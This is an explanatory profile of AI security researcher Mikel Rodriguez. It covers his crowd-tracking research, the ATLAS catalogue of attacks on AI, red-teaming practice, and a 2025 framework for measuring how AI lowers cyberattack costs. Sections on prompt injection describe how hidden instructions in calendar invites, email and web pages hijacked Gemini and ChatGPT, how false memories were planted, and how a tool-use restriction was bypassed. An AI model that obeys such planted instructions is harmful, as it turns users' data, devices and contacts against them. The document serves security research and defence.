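# Mikel Rodriguez on AI red teaming and evaluating AI cyberattack capabilities

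## From computer vision to AI security

Mikel Rodriguez is a computer scientist who works on the security of artificial intelligence. He studies how attackers can subvert AI systems and how much those systems can help attackers. At MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works largely for the US government, he helped create ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. He then led AI red teaming, the testing of AI systems from an attacker's side, at the laboratory Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), on which he is first author, sets out a way to judge which parts of a cyberattack AI makes easier. He returned to MITRE as a Fellow in July 2025. He did nearly all of this work as part of a team. He previously worked in computer vision, writing programs that recognise and follow people in video.

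### Recognising actions and tracking crowds

Rodriguez earned his doctorate at the University of Central Florida in 2010 under the computer vision researcher Mubarak Shah. His dissertation covered recognising human actions in video, including drone footage, and condensing long recordings into short summaries of the actions a user asks for.

Its starting point was a 2008 method that Rodriguez, Ahmed and Shah described in *Action MACH*. The method builds on template matching, in which a program slides a stored pattern across a video and reports where the two match. Existing templates could not combine many examples of an action into one pattern, so they worked poorly when people differed in build and speed. Action MACH combines a set of examples into a single template, or filter.

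The input is a set of clips, each showing one complete cycle of an action such as a jumping jack. The program stacks the frames of a clip into a block with width, height and time as its three dimensions. It replaces each pixel with the rate at which that pixel changes, so a motionless background largely disappears. A Fourier transform then rewrites the block as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the program lists the strengths of those waves in one long column. From the columns of all the clips it computes the filter *h*:

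h = (αC + βD + γS)⁻¹ m

Here *m* is the average of the columns, *C* describes the expected noise, *D* is the average power of the examples at each frequency, and *S* measures how far the examples vary from their average. The researcher sets the weights α, β and γ. Because *C*, *D* and *S* are diagonal matrices, the formula simply divides the average signal at each frequency by a weighted sum of the noise, power and variation at that frequency. Other things being equal, the filter keeps the frequencies at which the examples are similar and damps those at which they differ. The filter is called MACH, for "maximum average correlation height", because it maximises its average peak response to the training clips. It also limits the overall energy of the response, the differences between its responses to different examples, and the effect of noise.

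To find a match, the program turns *h* back into a block of video and slides it through new footage. At every position and moment it computes a score between 0 and 1. If the highest score passes a threshold, the program reports the action at that place and time. The threshold is the lowest peak score among the training clips, multiplied by a constant.

Filters built from simple pixel changes correctly classified 80.9% of clips in KTH, a standard collection in which 25 people perform six actions. A version built from motion directions, which needs a generalised Fourier transform for vectors, reached 88.66%. (One caption in the paper gives 86.66%, but the scores for the six actions average 88.66%.) Confusion between jogging and running was the most common error, making up about a third of the total. Accuracy was much lower on scenes from feature films, at 66.4% for kissing and 67.2% for slapping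 or hitting.

In *Are Correlation Filters useful for Human Action?*, Ali and Lucey (2010) soon challenged the value of correlation filters for recognizing human actions. Other researchers used the sports clips that Rodriguez and his co-authors had collected from television. *Action recognition*, a lecture from the French computing institute INRIA, lists the clips as one of three collections on which researchers compared newer methods.

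He next worked on tracking one person through a dense crowd. Earlier work had handled crowds that move in one direction, like a marathon. *Tracking in Unstructured Crowded Scenes* (Rodriguez, Ali and Kanade, 2009) dealt with places where people cross the same spot in different directions. Rodriguez explains in *Recent Crowd Analysis Projects* that a person at any point on a zebra crossing is as likely to be walking left as right, so a single typical direction doesn't help predict where they will go.

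The 2009 method uses the correlated topic model, a statistical model from text analysis that treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. For crowds, a "word" is a small movement at a particular place. The program divides the picture into a 36-by-24 grid and allows five movements in each cell (up, down, left, right or none), which gives 4,320 possible words. A "topic" is a pattern of crowd behaviour, such as people walking towards the right-hand end of the crossing. The model also learns which patterns occur together. When people are crossing in one direction, others are usually crossing in the other, and cars are seldom moving.

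The tracker uses these patterns when two estimates of a person's next position disagree. One extends the person's earlier path, and the other comes from the motion visible in the current frames. The tracker weights each estimate by how common its direction is at that spot. Suppose the model gives movement to the right a probability of 0.6 and movement upwards 0.2. If the first estimate points right and the second points up, the first gets three quarters of the weight.

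Rodriguez continued this work in Paris as a postdoctoral fellow in Willow, a computer vision group of INRIA and the École Normale Supérieure. The 2009 method learned its patterns from the same video in which it tracked people, so it needed the whole recording in advance and had little data to draw on when somebody did something unusual. In their 2011 paper, *Data-driven Crowd Analysis in Videos*, Rodriguez, Sivic and colleagues instead learned the patterns from 520 other crowd videos. For each new video, the program picks the 40 most similar scenes in the collection, searches them for patches of crowd that move like the patch around the tracked person, and uses the patterns from the three closest matches.

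For 100 people behaving typically, the borrowed patterns did about as well as patterns learned from the test video itself, with average errors of 47.47 and 46.93 pixels. With no learned patterns, the error was 86.24 pixels. But for rare behaviour, such as a person walking against the flow, the borrowed patterns cut the average error from 58.82 to 46.88 pixels. This was a small sample of 21 tracks.

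A second paper of 2011 dealt with finding people in the first place. In a packed crowd bodies hide one another, so a program has to look for heads, and a head can resemble a shoulder. Rodriguez, Laptev and colleagues, in *Density-aware person detection and tracking in crowds*, combined a head detector with a separate estimate of how many people occupy each part of the picture. The program chooses the set of detections *x* that makes this cost as low as it can:

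−sᵀx + xᵀWx + α‖D − Ax‖²

Each entry of *x* is 1 if the program accepts a head at that location and 0 otherwise. The first term favours locations with a high detector score *s*. The second rules out heads that overlap heavily. The third penalises any difference between the estimated density *D* and the density of the accepted heads, *Ax*. A doubtful head is therefore more likely to be accepted in a part of the picture that should be crowded, and less likely in one that should be nearly empty. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the program starts with no heads and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the total most, until no addition lowers it.

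Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed heads and false alarms, rose from 0.475 for the plain detector to 0.65 for the full system. The density estimate accounts for the smaller part of that gain, because discarding heads of an implausible size had already raised the score to 0.583, and linking detections across frames had raised it to 0.607. When the researchers supplied the true density instead of the estimate, the score reached 0.809, so a better estimate would have helped a good deal.

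### MITRE, the Pentagon and Google DeepMind

Rodriguez says he moved into security because of where people were using AI. In Indiana University's *Emerging challenges in securing frontier AI systems* (2024), an article on a talk he gave in autumn 2023, he mentions an early self-driving car that relied on computer vision and MITRE's projects in health, transport and national security. These high stakes convinced him that the systems had to be secure as well as accurate. An investigation into suspicious log-ins to a voice identification system then led him to consider how to red team whole AI systems, not just algorithms.

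Rodriguez held at least two posts during his first period at MITRE. RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Dr. Mikel Rodriguez*, lists him as director of machine learning research and leader of the red team at the Joint AI Center, which was then the Pentagon's office for adopting AI. He later directed MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center. UT Austin's *Mikel Rodriguez* also lists him as leader of the AI red team for the whole Defense Department.

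He also advised Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring machine learning into intelligence analysis. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set it up in April 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Accounts of his role differ. RSA Conference listed him as the project team's senior technical adviser, while a 2026 Oak Ridge National Laboratory speaker page, *Mikel Rodriguez PhD*, calls him its "Founding Technical Architect".

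It is also safer to say that Rodriguez helped lead the Defense Department red team than that he led it. He writes on his personal website that he "built and led" it. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, the slides for a 2023 talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues at the hacker conference DEF CON, introduces him as one of the four speakers and says he "helped lead" such teams. Others had leading roles too. A biography from the optics society SPIE credits Josh Harguess, a department manager in the same MITRE centre, with leading MITRE's own AI red team.

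Rodriguez was at MITRE in July 2022 and had moved to DeepMind by April 2023, according to the author notes in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on AI vulnerabilities that he wrote with 16 others. At DeepMind he co-founded and led a team that worked on deploying advanced AI securely, and he was on the core team for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. He also led red teaming on Gemini and tests of how far it could assist cyberattacks, according to ORNL. His group concentrated on the models, while a separate group at Google attacked the wider systems around them.

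On July 30, 2025, MITRE (2025) announced his return as a Fellow, a rank it reserves for a small number of senior scientists. The announcement also mentions his time as a special government employee at the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the US government adopt commercial technology. His personal website still describes the DeepMind post in the present tense, but the 2026 Oak Ridge page confirms that he now works at MITRE and lists him as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

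### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and the terms of the field

An attack on AI targets the AI system itself. An attacker might alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough that an image recognition system misreads it, or slip false examples into a model's training data. Musser and colleagues explain that such weaknesses can be harder to repair than ordinary software flaws because they arise from the training data and the training process together. Fixing them may require expensive retraining, and is sometimes impossible.

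An attack with AI uses an AI system as a tool, and the target can be any computer network. A criminal might have a language model search a bank's software for flaws or write malicious code. One incident can combine an attack on AI with an attack that uses it. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that a company's AI assistant will read, take control of the assistant, and use its access to steal customer records. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI, while the 2025 framework measures what AI adds to attacks on other targets.

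A red team tests a system by acting as a realistic attacker would, with the same goals, resources and limits. The US military coined the term. Brunner and colleagues contrast red teaming with adversarial testing, in which testers try individual attacks on a model, usually against one narrow safety rule. A red team might instead act as a criminal group trying to get past a company's automated abuse filters, and carry out the attack from start to finish.

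Security specialists often divide such an attack into stages. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven, which together make up the attack chain. For a theft of payroll records they might run as follows:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker finds out who works in a company's accounts department.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker hides malicious code in a file that looks like an invoice.
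3. **Delivery.** The attacker emails the file to a clerk.
4. **Exploitation.** The clerk opens it, and the code uses a flaw in the clerk's software to start running.
5. **Installation.** The code adds a program that will survive a restart of the computer.
6. **Command and control.** That program contacts the attacker's server and waits for orders.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker copies the payroll records.

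A defender who stops the attack at any one stage can prevent the theft.

MITRE's ATT&CK is a much more detailed catalogue of how attackers behave in conventional computer networks. It sorts that behaviour into tactics, which are what the attacker wants at a given step, and techniques, which are ways of getting it. In the payroll example, the tactic behind the email is "initial access", a first foothold in the network, and the technique is phishing. Using a stolen password to get in would be a different technique under the same tactic. The tactics have no fixed order, because real intruders skip steps and go back to earlier ones.

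Researchers often test whether an AI model can carry out such steps by giving it capture-the-flag challenges. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, somewhere in a test system, for example in a file that only an administrator should be able to open. Anyone who produces the string has solved the challenge. People learning computer security have long practised on these exercises. They are well suited to testing AI models because a program can check whether the model returned the right string, without human judgement.

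## Attacks on AI systems: the ATLAS catalogue and red teaming

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of ways to attack machine learning (ML) systems. Microsoft and MITRE released it with 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and the University of Toronto. They laid it out like ATT&CK so that security analysts could use it without learning a new format. The first entries were attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had found to work against ML systems in commercial use. Microsoft also drew on its own experience. For example, it had found that attackers stole models as a step towards fooling the originals, and combined attacks on models with ordinary methods such as phishing.

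### The case for starting from real attacks

Rodriguez gave two arguments for the project in an interview that MITRE published with the matrix. The first was that AI developers were repeating a mistake from the early internet. In the late 1980s, he said, people were just trying to make the internet work and did not build in security, and "we've been paying the price ever since". Deep learning had taken off so suddenly after 2012 that AI researchers had done the same. He thought it might not be too late to fix the basics.

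In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses said they did not have the right tools to secure their ML systems, which supports him on the lack of preparation. The survey doesn't show that attacks were common, and Charles Clancy, the head of MITRE Labs, said in the same interview that people often overstate the risks of AI and that attackers don't typically go for it first. Figures on how often attacks happened were also unreliable. Microsoft cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or misleading inputs, but Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, gave the forecast as 30% of all cyberattacks.

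Rodriguez also argued that red teams should base their tests on real incidents, because a team that tries to imagine every possible weakness will "never get anywhere". Real incidents also show how attackers combine weaknesses that academic researchers tend to study separately. However, a list of past attacks omits methods nobody has used yet. ATLAS partly makes up for this by including researchers' demonstrations, which now greatly outnumber its real incidents.

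In spring 2021, Citadel AI, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined Microsoft and MITRE to release a second version. It had more case studies and a new name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, or ATLAS. Christina Liaghati, operations manager of the MITRE centre that Rodriguez directed, told Eidson that the project needed a stronger name to attract more users.

### From incident to mitigation: a tax fraud

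One of the oldest entries concerns two people in China who got past the face recognition check on the Shanghai government's tax system. They set up a shell company and used the system to send invoices to supposed clients. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, they started in 2018 and collected $77 million. A security team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group reported the case.

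MITRE divides the fraud into eight steps and links them to tactics and techniques. An early one comes under Resource Development, the tactic of gathering the equipment, accounts or software that an attack needs. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, sets out the last three:

- The fraudsters used a virtual camera app, which supplies a prepared video in place of a live picture, to show the face recognition service a generated video. The tactic is AI Model Access, which means getting into a position to use or examine a model.
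- The service accepted the video, so the fraudsters could pass as the victim in the tax system. The tactic is Initial Access, and the technique is Evade AI Model.
- They sent the invoices. The tactic is Impact, and the technique is Financial Harm.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise on. One technique can serve several tactics. For example, MITRE also lists Evade AI Model under Defense Evasion because a criminal can use it to get malware past an AI-based scanner.

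MITRE lists mitigations by technique. Those for Evade AI Model include regular red teaming and deepfake detection, which looks for signs such as unnatural facial movements or faults in the pixels. MITRE added these two mitigations years after the fraud, and their listing is not evidence that either would have stopped it. Deepfake detection would have been little use in a similar ATLAS case from California, because the photographs were real. A man made fake driving licences from stolen personal details and photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig when he had to take a selfie for the identity check. He collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

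### The size of the catalogue and the strength of its evidence

ATLAS has grown quickly since its website opened, as the counts from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the July 2026 data file show:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 68 |

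The number of case studies doubled in ten months, but many of the new entries describe older events, so this doesn't mean that attacks doubled. In November 2025, for example, MITRE added a 2024 demonstration against Google's Gemini.

The totals also don't show how often attacks happen. MITRE classes 50 of the 68 cases as exercises, mostly demonstrations by researchers and red teams, and 18 as incidents. Some of those incidents did no known damage. In one, a researcher found a way into the source code of the face recognition company Clearview AI. In another, malicious software carried a message meant to fool AI-based scanners, but the message failed on every model the investigators tried. On the other hand, ATLAS can include only attacks that somebody noticed and made public.

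Since September 2025 each technique has carried a maturity label, which records the strongest kind of evidence for it. MITRE defines three:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The labels help defenders who want to deal with proven threats first. But a single incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "Realized", so the label doesn't distinguish a technique criminals use every week from one they tried once.

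Many of the recent additions concern AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as running commands or sending email with little supervision. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies by April 2026. The techniques for agents include planting false information in an agent's memory, stealing passwords from its settings and using its own tools to send data out. The mitigations include asking a person to approve important actions and limiting an agent's use of tools after it has read untrusted material. In July 2026 MITRE added limits on how many steps an agent may take and how much it may spend.

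MITRE also began publishing rapid reports on new threats. The first covered OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging accounts. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the team mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS to find the techniques attackers depend on. Yet all four OpenClaw cases added to ATLAS that month are classed as exercises. The exercises show that attacks on OpenClaw are practical. In one, 16 people installed a researcher's booby-trapped but harmless add-on within eight hours. But the exercises are weak evidence of which techniques criminals are most likely to choose.

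### How a red team exercise runs

At DEF CON 31 in 2023, Rodriguez and three Google colleagues described how they run a red team exercise. The team first decides who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. It takes these details from threat intelligence and assumes that attackers are rational and economical, so they will use the easiest route to their goal. Any part of the system may be a target, including the ordinary software around the model.

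The team assesses the threats, sets goals and finds out beforehand who will fix any flaws it discovers. It then agrees the methods and rules with the organisation's leaders, carries out the attack from start to finish and reports the flaws. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), co-written by DEF CON speaker Daniel Fabian, explains that Google's team may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages. The team may not bribe or threaten anyone, and it uses invented accounts in place of real customer data. Google's conventional red team may first break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can reach their target. The team logs everything it does, and the defenders later compare the log with their own records to see which actions they missed.

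Brunner and colleagues give a red team four roles:

- As adversary, it finds weaknesses before real attackers do.
- As sparring partner, it gives defenders practice in detecting an attack and responding to it.
- As storyteller, it turns technical flaws into an account of what they could cost the business.
- As data provider, it keeps records across exercises, so that the organisation can judge how well its defences work.

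The suspicious log-ins to a voice identification system that first led Rodriguez to think about testing whole AI systems involved a buffer overflow, according to Indiana University's account of his 2023 talk. In this old kind of software flaw, a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold, which sometimes lets an attacker run code. The attack also used OpenCV, a free software library mainly for processing images, but the university's article does not explain what part it played in a voice system. A team that tested only how well the model told voices apart could easily have missed the flaw.

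A red team that fails to break in has not shown that the system is safe. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to manipulating a person, because the same attempt may fail once and succeed the next time. If an attack works on 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it work (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After 300 tries, the chance is still about 5%. More attempts can reduce the uncertainty about that attack, but they reveal little about other attacks.

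This matters because there are few real attacks on AI to draw on. Fabian and Rosenblatt write of their "fortunate rarity (so far)" and consider red teaming especially useful for that reason. Rodriguez's advice to start from real incidents therefore works better as a check on realism than as a complete source of ideas. The Google team also reads new research to judge which attacks are practical and which are still too theoretical.

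### Prompt injection and the 2023 forecasts

At DEF CON, Brunner and colleagues divided the threats from language models into three levels. At the lowest level, the model behaves in ways its developer or user doesn't want, such as showing bias or making things up. At the middle level, the user is the attacker and tries to bypass the model's safety rules or extract private training data. At the highest level, an outsider takes control of the model and turns it against its user. The speakers expected these outsider attacks to become more important as companies connected models to other services. They warned of stolen user data, manipulation by advertisers and networks of hijacked AI agents.

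Outsiders usually attack through prompt injection, in which they supply text or other input that makes a model follow their instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or email. A language model processes its user's request and the web page together, and it can treat instructions in the page as if they came from the user. The speakers compared the problem to SQL injection, common on websites in the early 2000s, in which attackers typed database commands into a form and the site ran them.

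Rodriguez discussed the same danger in Indiana. Once a model reads material from anywhere on the web, he said, security changes from a contest between two sides to "a free for all". He also worried about models that could use tools, and gave the example of an uploaded image that makes a model open someone's calendar and reveal when they are free.

Later demonstrations confirmed these warnings. In August 2025 researchers at the security company SafeBreach showed that a calendar invitation could carry hidden instructions to Gemini. Gemini read the invitation when the victim asked about upcoming events, and a later reply from the victim set off the attack. According to MITRE, the researchers could make Gemini delete appointments, operate lights and windows in the victim's home, copy email and display promotions the attacker chose. In September 2025 the security company Radware hid instructions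 in an email to take control of ChatGPT's connected services. Radware showed that a hijacked assistant could forward the instructions to the victim's contacts, whose own assistants might then follow them. Rodriguez had also asked in Indiana what would happen when models remembered conversations for months. By 2024 a security researcher had planted false memories in ChatGPT that persisted across conversations.

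Criminals seem to have been slower to adopt the method. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, two of the 18 incidents involve instructions planted to turn a victim's AI tools against the victim, and both attacks failed. One was the message to AI-based scanners. In the other, someone planted instructions in Amazon's coding assistant to delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped them from running. A thief who did steal email from users of AI agents used an older trick, publishing a useful add-on, waiting until it was popular, and then releasing a version that secretly copied every message to the thief's address. This fits the speakers' assumption that attackers choose the easiest route. Successful prompt injections may also have gone unnoticed, since a victim may see nothing unusual.

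Defences have improved, but some have failed after small changes to an attack. Google stopped Gemini from using sensitive tools in the same conversation turn in which it read untrusted material, but in 2024 a researcher got round the rule by delaying the action until the next turn. OpenAI limited the web addresses that ChatGPT could construct, to stop data leaking through them, but Radware found another way to get the data out. Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote in March 2026 that prompt injection had become a significantly greater risk because agents now handle sensitive data and carry out long business tasks, so the 2023 forecast has held up well on this point.

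Rodriguez and his colleagues were also hopeful about automated red teaming, in which an AI system searches for the kinds of attacks that people used to craft by hand. Google now puts "a lot of effort" into it, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt, partly because real attackers use AI too. MITRE's July 2026 guidance recommends automation for varying attacks, repeating sequences and judging large numbers of responses. It leaves human testers to design attacks for a particular system, adapt to its defences and investigate surprises. The forecast was right about adoption, but neither Google's account nor MITRE's guidance shows how well automation works, because neither gives figures for how many additional flaws it finds.

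### Guiding human testers and sharing results

If human testers choose their own targets, many may try the same few things and leave large areas untested. STAR, a method that Rodriguez developed with colleagues, instead gives each tester an instruction generated from a template with variable parts. One instruction might be to elicit a stereotype about a particular religious group, and the next might specify a different group or kind of harm. Rodriguez calls STAR red teaming, but by the DEF CON definitions it is adversarial testing.

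The method also assigns people from a particular group to judge answers for harm to that group. When assessors disagree, an arbitration step uses their different views to reach a more reliable verdict. According to Rodriguez's summary, the main result was that the instructions covered more of the possible harms and gave a more detailed picture of the model's failures at no extra cost. Matching assessors to the group made their judgements more sensitive. The coverage still depends on which groups and harms the designers put into the template.

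Findings help other defenders only if organisations share them, and companies have reasons to keep their weaknesses secret. Clancy argued in 2020 that companies would report attacks only to a neutral body that protected their privacy, and offered MITRE as that body. By November 2023 the ATLAS community was planning to expand an anonymised collection of real attacks, according to MITRE (2023). Rodriguez co-authored two papers on the wider problem. The 2023 report by Musser and colleagues, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford, examined how far ordinary procedures for handling software flaws could also work for AI. It also covered what prevents organisations from sharing accurate information, the legal questions that attacks on AI raise, and where government support could help. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that organisations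 developing or deploying the most advanced AI systems report safety-critical information, not only security flaws, to government, other companies and civil society. Developers could use the reports to manage risks, and policymakers could use them to write better-targeted rules.

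## How the 2025 framework finds the costly stages of a cyberattack

A high score on capture-the-flag challenges suggests that an AI model could help attackers, but it doesn't show a company's security staff what to do about it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which Rodriguez, Raluca Ada Popa and four colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025 and revised in April, gives the example of a model that is good at reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. From the score alone, a company couldn't tell whether to make its software harder to take apart, change its plans for handling a break-in, or treat the skill as important only in a few unusual cases.

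According to the 2025 framework, the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to need a lot of time, money or skill. For example, specialists can spend months finding a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. That expense has largely limited such attacks to well-funded groups. If a model did much of the searching, less skilled people could attempt these attacks and skilled groups could run more of them.

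The 2025 framework measures how AI changes the cost of cyberattacks in much the same way that statisticians measure inflation. No single price shows how the cost of living is changing, so statisticians track a basket of typical goods. The framework's basket contains typical cyberattacks, and an evaluator estimates how far a new AI model lowers the cost of each. The evaluator chooses the attacks, finds their bottlenecks, designs tests for those bottlenecks and combines the results into one score.

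### Choosing the attacks

To fill the basket, the authors consulted experts from industry and universities and reviewed public databases, security companies' reports and Google's own threat intelligence. They chose attacks that are common, do serious harm and seem likely to benefit from AI. The result was seven types:

- **Phishing:** tricking people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password.
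- **Malware:** malicious software, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
- **Denial of service:** flooding a website or network with traffic until it stops working.
- **Man-in-the-middle:** secretly intercepting, and sometimes altering, messages between two parties.
- **SQL injection:** entering database commands into a website's forms.
- **Zero-day attack:** using a flaw before its maker knows of it.
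- **Cross-site scripting:** planting code in a website so that it runs in visitors' browsers.

The framework's main text describes only the first six types. The seventh appears in the version of the list given by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which uses the list as a starting point for its own method. They also point out that some types are not complete attacks, since phishing is often just the first step of a longer one. The types also overlap, because a zero-day attack can deliver malware.

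Choosing attacks that AI seems likely to help also weakens the comparison with inflation. A price index would overstate inflation if statisticians filled the basket with goods whose prices they expected to rise. Similarly, an average over these seven types probably overstates how much AI helps cyberattacks in general. This matters less to a defender who only wants to know which of the seven to prioritize.

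### The 12,000 records

In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) judged which attacks AI might help partly by using records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group collected the records, which helped them find common patterns. But most of the requests were for help with parts of an attack, such as researching a target or fixing code. The records show what attackers wanted from AI, not what an attack cost or whether it worked.

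The framework cites Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) for its data on misuse. That report covers how government-backed groups that Google already tracked used the Gemini web application. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. The framework's own examples include business email fraud, so its records may extend somewhat beyond that report. Even so, they could easily miss a group that used a rival company's chatbot or ran a freely available model on its own computers.

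The number of records from each country is a poor measure of who uses AI most. Google found that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini and that Russian groups used it little, but the Russian groups may have preferred other tools. Gemini also refused many openly malicious requests, so the records don't show what attackers could have done with a less restricted model. The records are also old by the standards of the field. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which also draws on investigations of break-ins, describes attackers shifting to "industrial-scale" use of AI.

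### Finding the bottlenecks

In general, the framework uses "bottleneck" to mean a stage where attackers face serious difficulty and defenders have a good chance of stopping them. It covers four kinds of cost: time, labour, specialist knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the attack against many targets. For each type of attack, it lists the main obstacles and how AI might reduce them. In phishing, for instance, one obstacle is learning enough about the victim to write a believable message, and a model can search public information much faster than a person.

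The researchers also surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to test them. The experts considered thirteen real attacks since 2010 and estimated the human-days and money each stage required. The researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year, which is $2,000 a day if a year has 250 working days. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total estimated resources.

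Weaponization, in which the attacker prepares the malicious code or file, took the largest average share, at 35.94%. Reconnaissance took 19.20%. Installation, in which the attacker secures lasting access to the victim's system, took the smallest share, at 3.20%. The other four stages together took about 42%.

The average for each stage seems to cover all thirteen attacks, although the paper's wording suggests that it covers only those in which the stage was a bottleneck. The narrower reading can't be right, because every share in such an average would be at least 10%, and one of the averages is 3.20%. The averages for the seven stages also add up to about 100%, as they should if each one covers all thirteen attacks.

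The dollar averages are much less stable than the percentages because of one attack, SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software. One dollar average is $525,000 with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it, so neither figure describes a typical attack well. If these are simple averages over thirteen and twelve attacks, SolarWinds alone adds about $6.6 million to the total (13 × $525,000 − 12 × $16,500), or roughly 13 years of one expert's salary. SolarWinds affects the average percentages less because it counts there as only one attack in thirteen.

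### From tests to a cost differential score

The next step is to test whether a model can reduce the resources an attacker needs at the bottlenecks. The framework calls for simulated networks with realistic complications, such as incomplete information and active defences. Evaluators should measure how long a task takes, how often the model succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily the model can repeat the task against other targets. They should compare the results with those of people working without the model.

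Evaluators then combine the measurements into a cost differential score, which summarises how much the model could lower the cost of attacks across the basket. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues suggest giving more weight to attacks or bottlenecks that are common or especially important, but they give no formula. One simple version would be:

score = Σₐ wₐ Σᵢ sₐᵢ rₐᵢ

Here *wₐ* is the weight of attack *a* (the weights add up to 1), *sₐᵢ* is the share of that attack's cost spent on stage *i*, and *rₐᵢ* is the fraction by which the model lowers that stage's cost. A score of 0.3 would mean that the model made the attacks 30% cheaper on average.

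Suppose a model cuts the cost of weaponization by 80% in every attack and changes nothing else. With equal weights, weaponization averages 35.94% of an attack's cost in the survey, so the cut would save 0.8 × 35.94%, or about 29% of the cost of an average attack. The same cut in installation would save 0.8 × 3.20%, or under 3%. A model that is good at weaponization should therefore concern a defender worried about falling costs more than one that is good at installation. But even if weaponization cost nothing, 64% of the average cost would remain. An 80% cut in both weaponization and reconnaissance would save about 44%.

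The 80% is invented for the example, and a real score would need measured savings. The 50 challenges built for the paper's own tests mainly recorded whether the model found the flag. A success rate can't be used directly in the formula, because a model that solves 40% of the tasks at one stage doesn't necessarily cut that stage's cost by 40%.

### How the stages affect one another

The example treats the cost of each stage as independent, but an attacker who does one stage well may spend less on the others. Murray and colleagues give the case of criminals who steal passwords to sell. Better research helps these criminals choose a profitable industry and write more convincing messages. An AI tool that improved their research could therefore lower the cost of each successful attack by more than research's share of that cost.

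Each stage's share of the cost also depends on whether one counts a single victim or a whole campaign, because the same reconnaissance and malicious file might serve thousands of phishing emails. Suppose an attacker pays for reconnaissance and weaponization once, at the survey's average shares, but repeats every other stage in full for each of 100 victims. Those two stages would then make up about 1.2% of the total cost instead of 55%, and an 80% cut in both would save about 1% of the total. Real campaigns usually fall between these extremes, because attackers can automate later stages too. Still, a ranking based on single attacks may not suit a defender who faces mass phishing.

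A stage can also account for little of an attack's cost and still stop many attacks. If half of the attempts that reach installation fail there, a tool that made installation always succeed would double the number of successes and halve the cost of each one. Eliminating the cost of installation without making it more reliable would save only 3.2%. The framework proposes measuring success rates, but the survey's cost shares don't show where attacks fail. They also don't show which stages beginners find hard, since a stage that takes an expert one day may be impossible for a beginner.

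### Estimating losses instead of costs

Murray and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI and other organisations, use a method that includes the chance that an attack fails. They estimate the yearly damage from a kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success does. If 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, 5% of those attempts succeeded and each success cost its victim $200,000, the expected yearly loss would be $10 million.

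The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into ATT&CK tactics, estimating the chance of completing each one given success in the one before, and multiplying these chances. The method allows for some dependence between steps but not for partial success in a step. They first estimate every number for attackers without useful AI, then estimate how each would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks in two public hacking tests.

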